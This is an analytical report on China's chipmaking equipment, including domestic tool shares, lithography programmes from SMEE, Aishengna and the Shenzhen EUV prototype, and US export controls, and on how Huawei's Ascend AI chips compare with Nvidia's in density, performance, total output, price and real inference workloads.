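SMIC could run its present lines for some time without buying more foreign machines, provided someone repairs the old ones, but expanding is harder. In February 2026, Zhao Haijun blamed "external factors" for SMIC's lack of supporting equipment to match the key machines it had bought early, according to the transcript in 業績會第一現場's *SMIC Q4 2025 Earnings Live Broadcast*. He did not say which equipment was missing or who makes it, so it could be American tools under export controls or ordinary machines with long delivery times.

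A mismatch like this matters because a wafer has to pass through every type of tool, most of them many times. For each type, the monthly limit is:

machines × wafers per hour × working hours ÷ passes per wafer

A production line can make only as many wafers as the type of machine with the lowest capacity allows. Using round guesses, if a lithography machine exposes 200 wafers an hour for 600 hours a month, and a 7 nm wafer needs 50 exposures on it, one machine is enough for 2,400 wafers a month. About eight would be enough for the 20,000 that Nikkei gives as the ceiling on China's advanced output. A real factory needs more, because it reserves machines for particular layers and keeps spares. Still, Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines by one estimate in Hindustan Times, though most are presumably busy with older chips and memory. A company that stocked up on lithography machines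 could easily end up short of etchers or inspection tools.

SMIC is furthest from doing without foreign parts and service. Tom's Hardware describes Chinese factories using outside engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines running. Chinese factories can reduce some of this dependence one part at a time. The 2023 controls stopped Lam Research from servicing some of its machines in China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the Chinese toolmaker Naura had since developed replacements for those machines' worn electrostatic chucks, which hold wafers in place. The factories still use the American machines but depend slightly less on Lam to maintain them.

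The memory maker YMTC has gone further. About half of its equipment came from American suppliers before the US restrictions of 2022, and the company is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). YMTC has an easier task than SMIC because modern NAND flash gains capacity by stacking memory cells in hundreds of layers, which relies more on etching and deposition than on lithography. Naura already supplies etchers for chips with more than 300 layers.

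### Domestic shares, tool by tool

Chinese tools made up 35% of Chinese factories' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to industry association figures cited by Tom's Hardware. The government's target was 30%. Bernstein, a broker, estimates their share of sales at just over a quarter in 2026, Hindustan Times reports. The association and Bernstein may define equipment differently, and the association has an interest in showing that the country met its target.

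| Step | Chinese share of purchases | Main Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and photoresist removal | About 50% (analysts' estimate, late 2025) | Naura, ACM Research |
| Etching | Over 40% (2025) | Naura, AMEC, SiCarrier |
| Deposition | Over 40% (2025) | Naura, SiCarrier |
| Inspection and measurement | 25% (2025) | SiCarrier |
| Lithography | 18% (2025) | SMEE, AMIES, Aishengna |
| Bonding | No comparable figure | |

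The figure for bonding is missing, even though both HBM and Huawei's folded chips depend on machines that join dies or wafers precisely. Most of the 18% for lithography consists of machines for older chips and for packaging, which use far coarser patterns than advanced chips do.

Each of these shares covers one year's purchases, but factories keep their machines for many years. If the domestic share rose evenly from 10% in 2022 to 35% in 2025 and total spending stayed level, Chinese machines would make up about 22% of what factories bought over those four years. Their share of all the machines in use would be lower still.

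Chinese toolmakers can gain a larger share of their home market without reducing imports. Goldman Sachs expects spending on chipmaking equipment in China to grow from $44.3 billion in 2026 to $60.7 billion in 2028, TrendForce reports. If the Chinese toolmakers' share rose from 35% to 50% over that period, foreign toolmakers' sales would still increase from $28.8 billion to $30.4 billion. In March 2026, China's equipment imports were still growing, though more slowly, according to TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026).

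Chinese toolmakers have also had more success on older lines than on the most advanced ones. Naura's etchers were in use at 14 nm by late 2025, but SMIC was only testing them on its 7 nm line. In 2025, Naura overtook the American inspection specialist KLA in total sales to become the world's fifth-largest toolmaker. Its sales came mainly from other kinds of machine, so they do not show that China has caught up in inspection.

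People inside the industry sound less confident than its sales would suggest. In March 2026, SMIC's co-founder Wang Yangyuan and the heads of YMTC, Naura and the design-software firm Empyrean called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for national consolidation.

### The rule that half of new tools must be Chinese

Chipmakers that want state approval to build or expand a factory must now show that at least half of the new equipment will be Chinese. Reuters learned of the unpublished rule from three people familiar with it. The authorities usually reject applications that fall short, but they make exceptions when supply is tight and are more lenient with advanced lines, which need some tools that China does not yet make. One of the sources said Beijing eventually wants factories to use only Chinese equipment.

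A chip factory could meet the 50% rule without buying Chinese lithography machines. If lithography takes a quarter of its tool budget and inspection another 15%, it can import all of both and still comply by buying Chinese etchers, deposition tools and cleaning machines. Tom's Hardware therefore goes too far in arguing that the rule guarantees customers for China's new lithography machines regardless of quality. The rule puts the most pressure on chipmakers to switch where Chinese tools are already good.

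The 50% rule also cannot explain much of the growth so far. Officials began telling chipmakers about it only in the months before December 2025, after the domestic share had already more than tripled. A former Naura employee told Reuters that SMIC and others used to prefer American equipment and hardly gave Chinese firms a chance until the 2023 controls forced them to. Toolmakers improve their machines by seeing how they perform in a working factory, so the controls gave Chinese toolmakers experience that subsidies had not. One of Reuters' sources does credit the rule with speeding up Naura's recent work on etching.

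Orders for domestic lithography equipment are still small. State-affiliated bodies placed a record 421 orders for domestic lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan (around $120 million). That is roughly the price of one and a third of ASML's immersion machines. The average order was worth only 2 million yuan, so most must have been for parts.

### Lithography: four stages of progress

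News reports often treat very different achievements as a working lithography machine. A light source that works in a laboratory is an early step. The whole machine then has to print a pattern on a wafer, and for production it must do so accurately, quickly and almost without interruption for months. JP Morgan analysts quoted in Reuters' *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026) say that what matters is yield, overlay (the error in lining up one layer with another), throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs. Finally, a country needs enough of these machines to make a difference.

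| Programme | Light | Prints wafers | Reliable production | Useful volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMEE dry machines (i-line and KrF) | Yes | Yes | Yes, by SMEE's account | For coarse layers only |
| Yuliangsheng immersion prototype | Yes | In tests at SMIC | Not shown | No |
| Aishengna immersion machine | Yes | Reportedly | Not shown | About 5 planned for 2026, 20 for 2027 |
| EUV prototype in Shenzhen | Yes | No working chips | No | No |

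### SMEE's dry machines

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002, is China's oldest lithography company. Its machines are dry, meaning they have no water between the lens and the wafer. The simplest kind, called i-line, uses 365 nm light from a lamp. More advanced machines use lasers at 248 nm (KrF) or 193 nm (ArF).

SMEE showed a model of a new platform for i-line and KrF machines in November 2026. According to *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*, an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, SMEE's machines have processed more than 10 million wafers in mass production, with an operating rate above 92%. That total does not necessarily imply many machines, because four could process 10 million wafers in about three years if each exposed 100 wafers an hour for 92% of the year, or about 800,000 wafers a year.

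These are company claims, but they are plausible for coarse layers, which advanced chips also include. SMEE says its machines match foreign ones in imaging and are catching up in overlay and speed, implying that they still trail in both. A KrF machine that China announced in 2024 had an overlay error of 25 nm, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Claims "Deep Ultraviolet Lithography Equipment Represents a Significant Technological Leap"*. In December 2025 SMEE won a government contract worth 110 million yuan for a KrF machine with the same 110 nm resolution and an overlay error of 15 nm. That is real progress, but ASML's best immersion machines achieve 2.5 nm.

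SMEE has had much more trouble with finer patterns. Tom's Hardware reports that its 90 nm ArF machine, the SSA600, was in mass production in 2025. But *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026 by AI Futures Project, a group known for its AI forecasts, finds that sales have been negligible since the first prototype in 2011. SMEE may well be able to build the machine but unable to find factories that want it. In 2023 state media reported that SMEE had developed a 28 nm immersion machine, but the report soon disappeared from the web, and no factory has put the machine into use.

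### The immersion machines from Shanghai

Immersion DUV machines matter most for SMIC, because its 7 nm processes depend on them. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing one from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai startup founded in 2022 and affiliated with the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. The newspaper compared it with ASML's NXT:1950i, a machine from the late 2000s. Yuliangsheng had reportedly delivered three machines to factories by the end of 2025, and SMIC hoped to use the design on production lines from 2027.

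On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported, citing two unnamed people, that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing immersion machines. A day later, a single source told Reuters that the company was Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Two state-owned shareholders founded it in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan of registered capital. It has no website and discloses nothing about its work.

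Aishengna has taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, according to Reuters' source, and company records list Aishengna and Yuliangsheng at the same address. The machine SMIC tested in 2025 and the one now in production are therefore probably two stages of one programme. Counting them as separate breakthroughs is likely to overstate China's progress.

"Mass production" is also a generous term for a plan for about five machines in 2026, which would go to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT for testing on their lines. Aishengna's machine reportedly prints 28 nm-class patterns in one exposure and can reach 7 nm with multi-patterning, but Aishengna has published no figures for speed or overlay. Reuters' source said the machine needs more testing and is far from matching ASML's models.

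Commentators usually compare Aishengna's plans with ASML's output, which is far larger. ASML ships about 130 immersion machines a year and plans to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027, according to ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). That increase alone is nearly twice the 20 machines Aishengna hopes to build that year.

But ASML supplies the whole world, and SMIC needs far fewer machines. If a Chinese machine ran at half the speed and for half the hours assumed in the earlier illustration, it could support 600 wafers a month at 7 nm. Twenty machines could then support 12,000, more than half of Nikkei's figure for China's entire advanced output. The planned number of machines would therefore be useful if they were good enough. The greater doubt is about overlay, because errors in SMIC's multi-patterning add up over many exposures, and a machine that works well for 28 nm chips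 could still ruin most 7 nm ones.

TrendForce (2026) relays reports that China's own lithography machines use mostly domestic parts, but that some critical ones come from Japan and delays at local suppliers have held back production. Tom's Hardware writes "many" critical parts instead of "some". Either way, Japan could slow or stop production of the machines by restricting components.

### The EUV prototype

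China's EUV programme is at a much earlier stage. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year, with help from former ASML engineers. According to Jacobs's summary of the report in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, the prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip. Tom's Hardware says it had not even exposed a wafer, which would put it a stage further back.

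The government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Neither date refers to commercial production. A single working chip would show that the machine can print. ASML took more than a decade to go from demonstration machines to large-scale production.

One obstacle is the power of the light source. The photoresist needs a certain dose of energy, so a weaker source means a longer exposure. A group at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 W, while ASML's production sources deliver about 600 W. All else equal, a machine with the Harbin source would expose about a sixth as many wafers an hour. Another group, led by former ASML scientist Lin Nan, fires a solid-state laser at a target and converts 3.42% of the laser's energy into EUV light. Commercial use requires about 5.5%, so this design would need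 1.6 times as much laser power to produce the same amount of light. These are laboratory results, and the Shenzhen machine may use a different source.

The mirrors may be even harder to make. Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machine guides it with mirrors, and even very good ones reflect only about 70%. After ten such mirrors, 2.8% of the light is left. If each reflected 65%, only 1.3% would be left, and the machine would run about half as fast. The mirrors must also be smooth and precisely aligned, or the pattern blurs. The German company Carl Zeiss makes them for ASML. A Chinese institute in Changchun got EUV light through a working optical system in early 2025, but its optics were still less accurate than Zeiss's.

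The prototype also contains parts from old ASML machines and export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025). Salvaged parts are useful for research because engineers can work on the whole machine while others learn to copy the components, but a manufacturer could not rely on them to produce dozens of machines a year.

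### Forecasts and events

In June 2026, a month before the news about Aishengna, the AI Futures Project estimated when Chinese machines would be in large-scale commercial use. It added the time ASML or the wider industry took to get from one milestone to another to a Chinese starting date.

| Machine | Time taken elsewhere | Chinese starting point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV for 7 nm | 30 years, first DUV research machine to TSMC's 7 nm (1988–2018) | SMEE founded, 2002 | 2032 |
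| | 27 years, ASML's first KrF machine to TSMC's 7 nm (1991–2018) | SMEE's first KrF machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| | 8 years, similar ASML machine to one capable of 7 nm (2007–2015) | Yuliangsheng prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
| | 11 years, similar ASML machine to TSMC's 7 nm (2007–2018) | Yuliangsheng prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV for 5 nm | 23 years, industry consortium to TSMC's 5 nm (1997–2020) | Made in China 2025, 2015 | 2038 |
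| | 23 years, as above | Serious development effort, 2021 | 2044 |
| | 12 years, later demonstration machine to TSMC's 5 nm (2008–2020) | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
| | 14 years, earlier demonstration machine to TSMC's 5 nm (2006–2020) | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

The forecast's mid-2030s date for commercial immersion machines refers to machines making 7 nm chips on a large scale, not to the first few deliveries, so the July news undermines it less than ChinaTechNews suggested. The forecast already included Yuliangsheng's target of mass production in 2027 and predicted a machine like the NXT:1950i at that point. If the reports about Aishengna are right, production started about a year early, which would move the two estimates based on Yuliangsheng to 2032 and 2035. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) errs in the other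 direction, because its full headline gives only the latest of the project's four estimates, 2038, for the first viable 7 nm-capable machine.

UBS appears much more optimistic than the AI Futures Project, but they could both be right, because UBS is forecasting when China will mass-produce immersion machines and the AI Futures Project is forecasting when those machines will be used for 7 nm chips. According to TrendForce, UBS expects high-volume production by 2028 to 2031. The bank places China roughly where ASML was in 2004, when ASML shipped its first immersion machine. ASML introduced the NXT:1950i in 2009 and the 7 nm-capable NXT:1980Di in 2015. Adding the six years between those two models to UBS's dates gives 2034 to 2037, close to the AI Futures Project's range.

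Both forecasts rely heavily on ASML's history, and China may well be faster than ASML was. Its engineers know which designs worked, can hire people who built them, and can take apart machines that Chinese factories own. The AI Futures Project also expects AI to help with software and simulation, but leaves this out of its estimates. But Chinese optics and materials suppliers have much less experience than Zeiss and ASML's other partners did. Chipmakers will also be reluctant to risk valuable wafers on a worse machine while they have ASML's.

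SMIC already knows how to make 7 nm chips on ASML machines, so a good enough Chinese machine would fit into an existing process. TSMC, by contrast, needed three years after the NXT:1980Di appeared to bring 7 nm into production. SMIC's advantage deserves more weight than the project gives it, and it favours the early end of the range for large-scale 7 nm production, around 2032 or 2033. Epoch AI also expects advanced Chinese lithography machines only after 2030. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis is more optimistic, predicting in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030.

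Forecast dates for EUV differ mostly because they refer to different stages. Project insiders forecast working chips in 2030, while the AI Futures Project forecasts large-scale production in the late 2030s. UBS thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within ten years. If UBS is right, China won't have a usable production machine before 2036, though the Shenzhen prototype might still make a few test chips before then.

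### Photoresist and optics

A fully Chinese lithography machine would still need photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that records the pattern. James reports that Chinese producers have less than 1% of the market for the ArF immersion type, and the AI Futures Project gives a similarly low share for KrF. Chinese work on EUV photoresist has barely begun. Japan is the main foreign source of photoresist.

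Losing access to photoresist would hurt a factory faster than losing access to new machines. A chipmaker can stock up on machines before a ban and use them for years, as SMIC has done. Photoresist is used up with every wafer and keeps only for months, so a ban could stop production altogether, not just expansion. A replacement also has to work with the existing process, because a small change in how the chemical responds to light can alter the width of every line. SMEE says that over 90% of the key components in its front-end machines (those that print circuits on wafers, as opposed to packaging machines) come from China, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026), but that figure does not cover photoresist.

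Optics create a different kind of dependence. A lens or mirror lasts for years, but few companies can make one accurate enough. The best supplier is the Zeiss subsidiary that makes ASML's EUV optics. ASML owns 24.9% of the subsidiary, which is under contract to work exclusively with ASML. In 2013 ASML also bought Cymer, which makes its light sources. Chinese machine builders therefore cannot order the best components, even where no government forbids the sale. They have to buy second-hand, go through intermediaries or develop their own.

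### The controls in 2026, and the MATCH Act

Export controls ban sales of EUV machines and the best immersion DUV machines to China, but restrictions on other lithography machines depend on the buyer. A Chinese factory that makes older chips can still import ASML's NXT:1980Di, while SMIC's advanced plants cannot buy new immersion machines. This arrangement is weak because the NXT:1980Di can also make 7 nm chips. Once the machine is in China, foreign governments have to rely on inspections, records and maintenance visits to know how its owner uses it.

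Chinese companies used the opening to buy more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+. Hindustan Times' estimate of 340 machines is more than double the number at the end of 2023, which implies that companies added at least 170. If they bought 170 machines for $13 billion, the average price would be about $76 million. A new immersion machine costs nearly $90 million and dry ones cost less, so the two estimates are consistent.

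The April 2026 order that halted some American tool shipments to Hua Hong took the same approach by singling out two plants. The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress that month, would go much further. The House version names SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT, YMTC and Huawei, three of which are also the first customers for Aishengna's machines. It would restrict most DUV sales, as well as repairs, spare parts and software updates for machines already in China.

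The bill would first give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies time to adopt matching rules. Reports give the deadline as either 150 days or eight months. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) says that the Senate version allows 150 days plus a conditional extension of up to 90, for a total of up to eight months. If diplomacy failed and further delay threatened American security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict the foreign machines itself. On 25 November the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said his government was working to stop the act from passing. In early December Congress had not decided whether to pass it as part of the annual defence bill.

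The ban on servicing would matter more at first than the ban on sales. SMIC could maintain its present output without new machines, but it could lose output without maintenance as machines drifted out of alignment or waited for parts. Multi-patterning leaves little room for misalignment. How quickly output would fall depends on how much Chinese engineers can already repair themselves, and no public evidence settles that.

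ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, but the 2023 controls did speed up development at Chinese makers of etching and deposition tools. A lithography specialist who writes as Lithos Graphein predicts in Hindustan Times that if ASML had to stop servicing its machines, Aishengna would probably take over, hire ASML's local staff and learn from the machines' parts and data. That could be excellent training, but Aishengna would suddenly have to look after more than 300 ASML machines, while it would have built about 25 of its own by the end of 2027 if all goes to plan.

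## How far behind: years, performance, cost and total output

Without better lithography machines, SMIC can pack transistors only a little more densely before the 2030s. Huawei can still improve its AI processors through bigger packages, better designs and better software, and it can try to make more of them. These factors change at different rates, so the gap between Huawei and Nvidia depends on the measure. In late 2026, Nvidia led by a factor of about 2 in transistor density, 17.5 in the arithmetic speed of its newest chip and 26 in total computing output, but by a factor of less than 3 on one real workload.

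### Transistor density

Nvidia's newest processor, Rubin, uses TSMC's N3P process, which has about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. SMIC's N+3 process has 113 million, about half as many. Nvidia plans to move to TSMC's A16 process in 2028 with its Feynman processors, at about the time Huawei's accelerators move to SMIC's N+4, which has 137 million. Epoch AI's figures imply at least 250 million for A16, so TSMC's density would still be about twice SMIC's.

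Even so, the lag in years is growing. SMIC's N+3 came out five years after TSMC's N5 and is still less dense. N+4 should match N5, but Huawei's first accelerator on N+4 will come eight years after N5. The density ratio can hold steady while the delay grows because TSMC has slowed down too. Its density rose only about 60% between N5 and N3P.

Nvidia's Feynman will reportedly stack two layers of logic, which would give it more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, nearly four times the density of N+4. Counting by footprint also inflates the density of Huawei's folded phone chip. Per layer, TSMC's density is still about twice that of N+4.

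### Performance per chip

Chip companies rate AI processors in petaflops (PFLOPS), or quadrillions of arithmetic operations a second. The rating depends on the number format. FP8 stores each number in 8 bits, while FP4 uses 4 bits and is less precise. A chip that supports both can usually do at least twice as many operations a second in FP4.

The Ascend figures below are from Huawei's September 2026 roadmap, as listed in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Most of the Nvidia figures are from Epoch AI and Tom's Hardware, and the B200's arithmetic ratings are from TMTPost's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*.

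| Chip | Available | FP8 (PFLOPS) | FP4 (PFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | Late 2023 | 2 | None | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B200 | Late 2024 | 4.5 | 9 | 8 |
| Nvidia B300 | Late 2025 | About 5 | 13.5 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | 17.5 | 35 | 19–22 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 | 4 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 8 | 2.4 |
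| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 38.4 |

For the H200 and B300, the FP8 column lists half the figures given by Tom's Hardware, which appear to include sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and doubles Nvidia's ratings. On an equal basis, the 960DT matches the H200's FP8 speed. Tom's Hardware uses the higher H200 figure and so concludes that the 960DT will be half as fast.

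The H100, which began shipping in 2022, has the same arithmetic speed as the H200. The 950DT is half as fast in FP8, but it has an FP4 mode and the H100 does not, so the two chips are about equal on a model that tolerates 4-bit numbers. In FP4, Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950DT, and Rubin is 17.5 times as fast.

Such ratios change sharply whenever either company launches a product. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that Huawei originally planned the 960 for late 2027 but has moved the 960DT to the first quarter of that year. The 960DT will cut Rubin's lead in FP4 from 17.5 times to 8.75 times, until Nvidia launches something faster.

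The lag in years is steadier. The 960DT will match the H100's FP8 speed more than four years after the H100 appeared. In FP4, the Ascend 970 should slightly exceed the B300 about three years after the B300's launch, but in FP8 it will still be slower than the B200, which dates from late 2024. Epoch AI's estimate that the lag will be three to four years until at least 2030 fits these plans well, though the lag would be slightly longer judged by FP8 alone.

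Huawei has also changed the planned performance of the Ascend 970. The 2025 plan, summarised in Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, listed 4 PFLOPS in FP8 and 8 in FP4. The current plan has 10% less in FP8 and 75% more in FP4, so the change helps only if developers can use 4-bit numbers. Huawei has kept its dates so far. It promised the 950PR for early 2026 and the 950DT for the end of that year, and both were in use by December.

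The ratings describe chips that meet their full specification, and many don't. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, found many variants of the 950 that differ in core count and memory. They explain that only a fraction of the dies and memory stacks reach the target, so Huawei sorts both into grades and pairs weaker memory with weaker logic. This may be why TMTPost lists the 950DT at only 0.8 PFLOPS in FP8.

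### Total output in 2026

Epoch AI compares the two companies' production in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's FP8 rating by the H100's 1.979 PFLOPS and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Huawei's older 910C has no FP8 mode, so its FP16 (16-bit) speed is compared with the H100's. The estimate of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 breaks down as follows, with the 910C's value inferred from the total.

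| Chips | Units | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 160,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | About 0.79 | 340,000 |
| All Ascends | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 880,000 |
| All Nvidia AI chips | 5.9 million | 3.9 | 23 million |

Nvidia makes 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip has 6.6 times the computing power. Nvidia therefore produces 26 times as much computing power in total, so Huawei's output is 3.8% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI puts this figure at 6% at most, even at the extremes of its confidence intervals.

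The new 950 counts for less than the 910C it replaces, roughly in proportion to its smaller dies, but part of the difference comes from the number formats. If the 910C had to run an 8-bit model at its 16-bit speed, it would count for only 0.39, and Huawei's total would drop to about 710,000, or 3.1% of Nvidia's.

The weakest supply assumptions have a limited effect on Huawei's estimated share, which would still be 3.3% without the 240,000 950DTs whose Chinese HBM is in doubt.

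Comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's leaves out other suppliers in both China and the United States. If Cambricon makes the 500,000 accelerators it planned for 2026 and each performs as well as an Ascend 950, they would add about 250,000 H100-equivalents to China's total. Google and AMD also make large numbers of accelerators, which would add to the American total.

### From 2026 to 2030

Epoch AI also estimates what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. The estimate for 2026 is about 120,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.5% of Nvidia's output. By 2028 it approaches 1 million, about 1% of Nvidia's nearly 100 million. Even at the end of the uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei, Nvidia makes more than 20 times as much.

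This case is narrower than "domestic production" because it excludes the 950PR. Including that chip would raise the 2026 figure to about 500,000, or 2.2%. The 960PR on the new roadmap has only a quarter of the 960DT's memory bandwidth, which again suggests memory cheaper than HBM, so Huawei seems to be keeping that option open.

The gap in the HBM-only case is the product of two ratios:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
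|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total output | About 200× | About 100× |

The memory shortfall shrinks because CXMT's HBM production is growing from almost nothing, while Nvidia's suppliers start from a much larger base.

Nvidia will get far more computing power from each gigabyte of memory than Huawei will. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to be selling mostly Rubin Ultra chips by 2028, each with 38 PFLOPS in FP4 and 256 GB of memory. Huawei's main chip that year, the Ascend 960, has 4 PFLOPS and 288 GB in the version Epoch AI uses.

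Part of this widening comes from Nvidia's response to the memory shortage. According to early reports, Rubin Ultra would have 1 TB of memory. With that much memory and twice Rubin's arithmetic speed, Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte would be roughly fourfold instead of ninefold. Huawei could also pair less memory with more logic, but it would then need more wafers from SMIC.

In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Chinese companies process 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, which is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, only 12 to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. Epoch AI assumes that the Ascend 980 reaches 16 PFLOPS in FP4. Huawei has since promised 28 PFLOPS, but its FP8 target of 7.2 PFLOPS is slightly below what Epoch AI's figure implied, so the total in H100-equivalents would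 barely change.

The scenario also needs a lot of logic chips. It implies about 4 million Ascend 980s. If N+4 gives 20% more performance per area, each 980 would need about six times as much silicon as a 950. At the yield assumed earlier, 25 Ascend 950s per wafer, making them would take 80,000 wafers a month, close to all of China's near-term target for advanced chips. Better chip design could reduce that number, but memory would still not be the only obstacle.

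Smuggling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would not close much of the gap with Nvidia either. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could buy at home, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach 11% of Nvidia's output.

### Price and performance per dollar

Epoch AI had no firm price for the 950DT, so it assumed $20,000, compared with $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the B300 provides about 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

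The price then rose, and in September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for a 950DT card, according to a Reuters story in Mint, *Chinas AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) converts this to $37,255. Reuters reports an increase of 20 to 50% in two months, while Bloomberg, cited in *Huawei-Aktie*, reports about 60% in three. A 60% rise implies an earlier price of about $23,000, so Epoch AI's assumption of $20,000 was reasonable at the time.

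| Chip and price | FP4 arithmetic (TFLOPS per dollar) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s per dollar) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 at $40,000 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Ascend 950DT at $20,000 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Ascend 950DT at $37,255 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Ascend 950PR at 80,000 yuan (about $12,000) | 0.17 | 0.13 |

At the new price, the B300 gives about 6 times as much arithmetic and nearly twice as much bandwidth per dollar as the 950DT. The main cause is the high price of grey-market HBM, according to Mint. The 950PR does not use HBM and now gives much more arithmetic per dollar than the 950DT, about half as much as the B300, although its price has also risen by about a third since the start of the year.

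However, a Chinese company can't simply order a B300 for $40,000. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* cites a plan to install 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. That is about $70,000 per chip, presumably including servers and networking. Smuggled chips may also be seized. The table therefore shows how competitive Huawei would be if Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips freely.

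### Memory bandwidth and the test with real users

A processor rarely reaches its rated arithmetic speed. While a language model writes its answer, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, the arithmetic units are often waiting for data from memory. The 950DT has half the memory bandwidth of a B200 or B300, a smaller gap than in arithmetic speed. The gap in total output is also smaller when measured by bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that, with Chinese HBM alone, the total bandwidth of the chips Huawei makes is 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

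On 1 December 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published operating data comparing Huawei's 950DT chips with an unnamed rival chip during an afternoon peak, with both running its V4.1 Flash model for real users. The industry generally takes the rival to be Nvidia's B200 or GB200, according to HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入*.

| | Ascend 950DT | Rival chip |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first token | 277 milliseconds | 205 milliseconds |
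| Output speed for each user | 138 tokens a second | 239 tokens a second |
| Revenue per card per hour, at off-peak prices | 118 yuan | 318 yuan |

The rival earned 2.7 times as much per B200 as DeepSeek did per 950DT, although the B200's rated FP4 speed is 4.5 times as high. According to *Huawei-Aktie*, the 950DT's new price matches the B200's, so the rival would also earn about 2.7 times as much per dollar spent on cards. DeepSeek did not disclose what it paid for the chips or how much electricity they used, as Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* points out.

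The workload suited the Ascend because it required little prompt processing, which depends on arithmetic. Prompts averaged 98,000 tokens, but the system could reuse earlier work for 97.2% of the input, so most of its work was generating answers. The revenue figures also don't account for the rival answering each user 70% faster. At equal speed per user, a 950DT generates only about 30% as many tokens as a GB200, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*.

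The gap also depends on how many people share a card. TMTPost read these figures off DeepSeek's published curves for writing answers:

| Users per card | 950DT (tokens a second) | B200 (tokens a second) | 950DT as a share of B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

With 8 users, both chips spend much of their time on delays that faster hardware does little to shorten. With 256 users, the Ascend falls below the 50% that its bandwidth would suggest, so its weaker arithmetic is probably slowing it too. The nearly equal result with 8 users has little commercial relevance, because an operator has to serve many users per card to make money. TMTPost estimates that DeepSeek was serving about 64 per card.

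Even so, a 250,000-yuan Ascend card earning 118 yuan an hour would recover its purchase price in about three months of continuous peak load, before counting servers, electricity and staff. Cards are often less busy than that, so it could take longer. But a company that has users waiting and cannot get enough Nvidia chips has good reason to buy Ascends even if they look like poor value.

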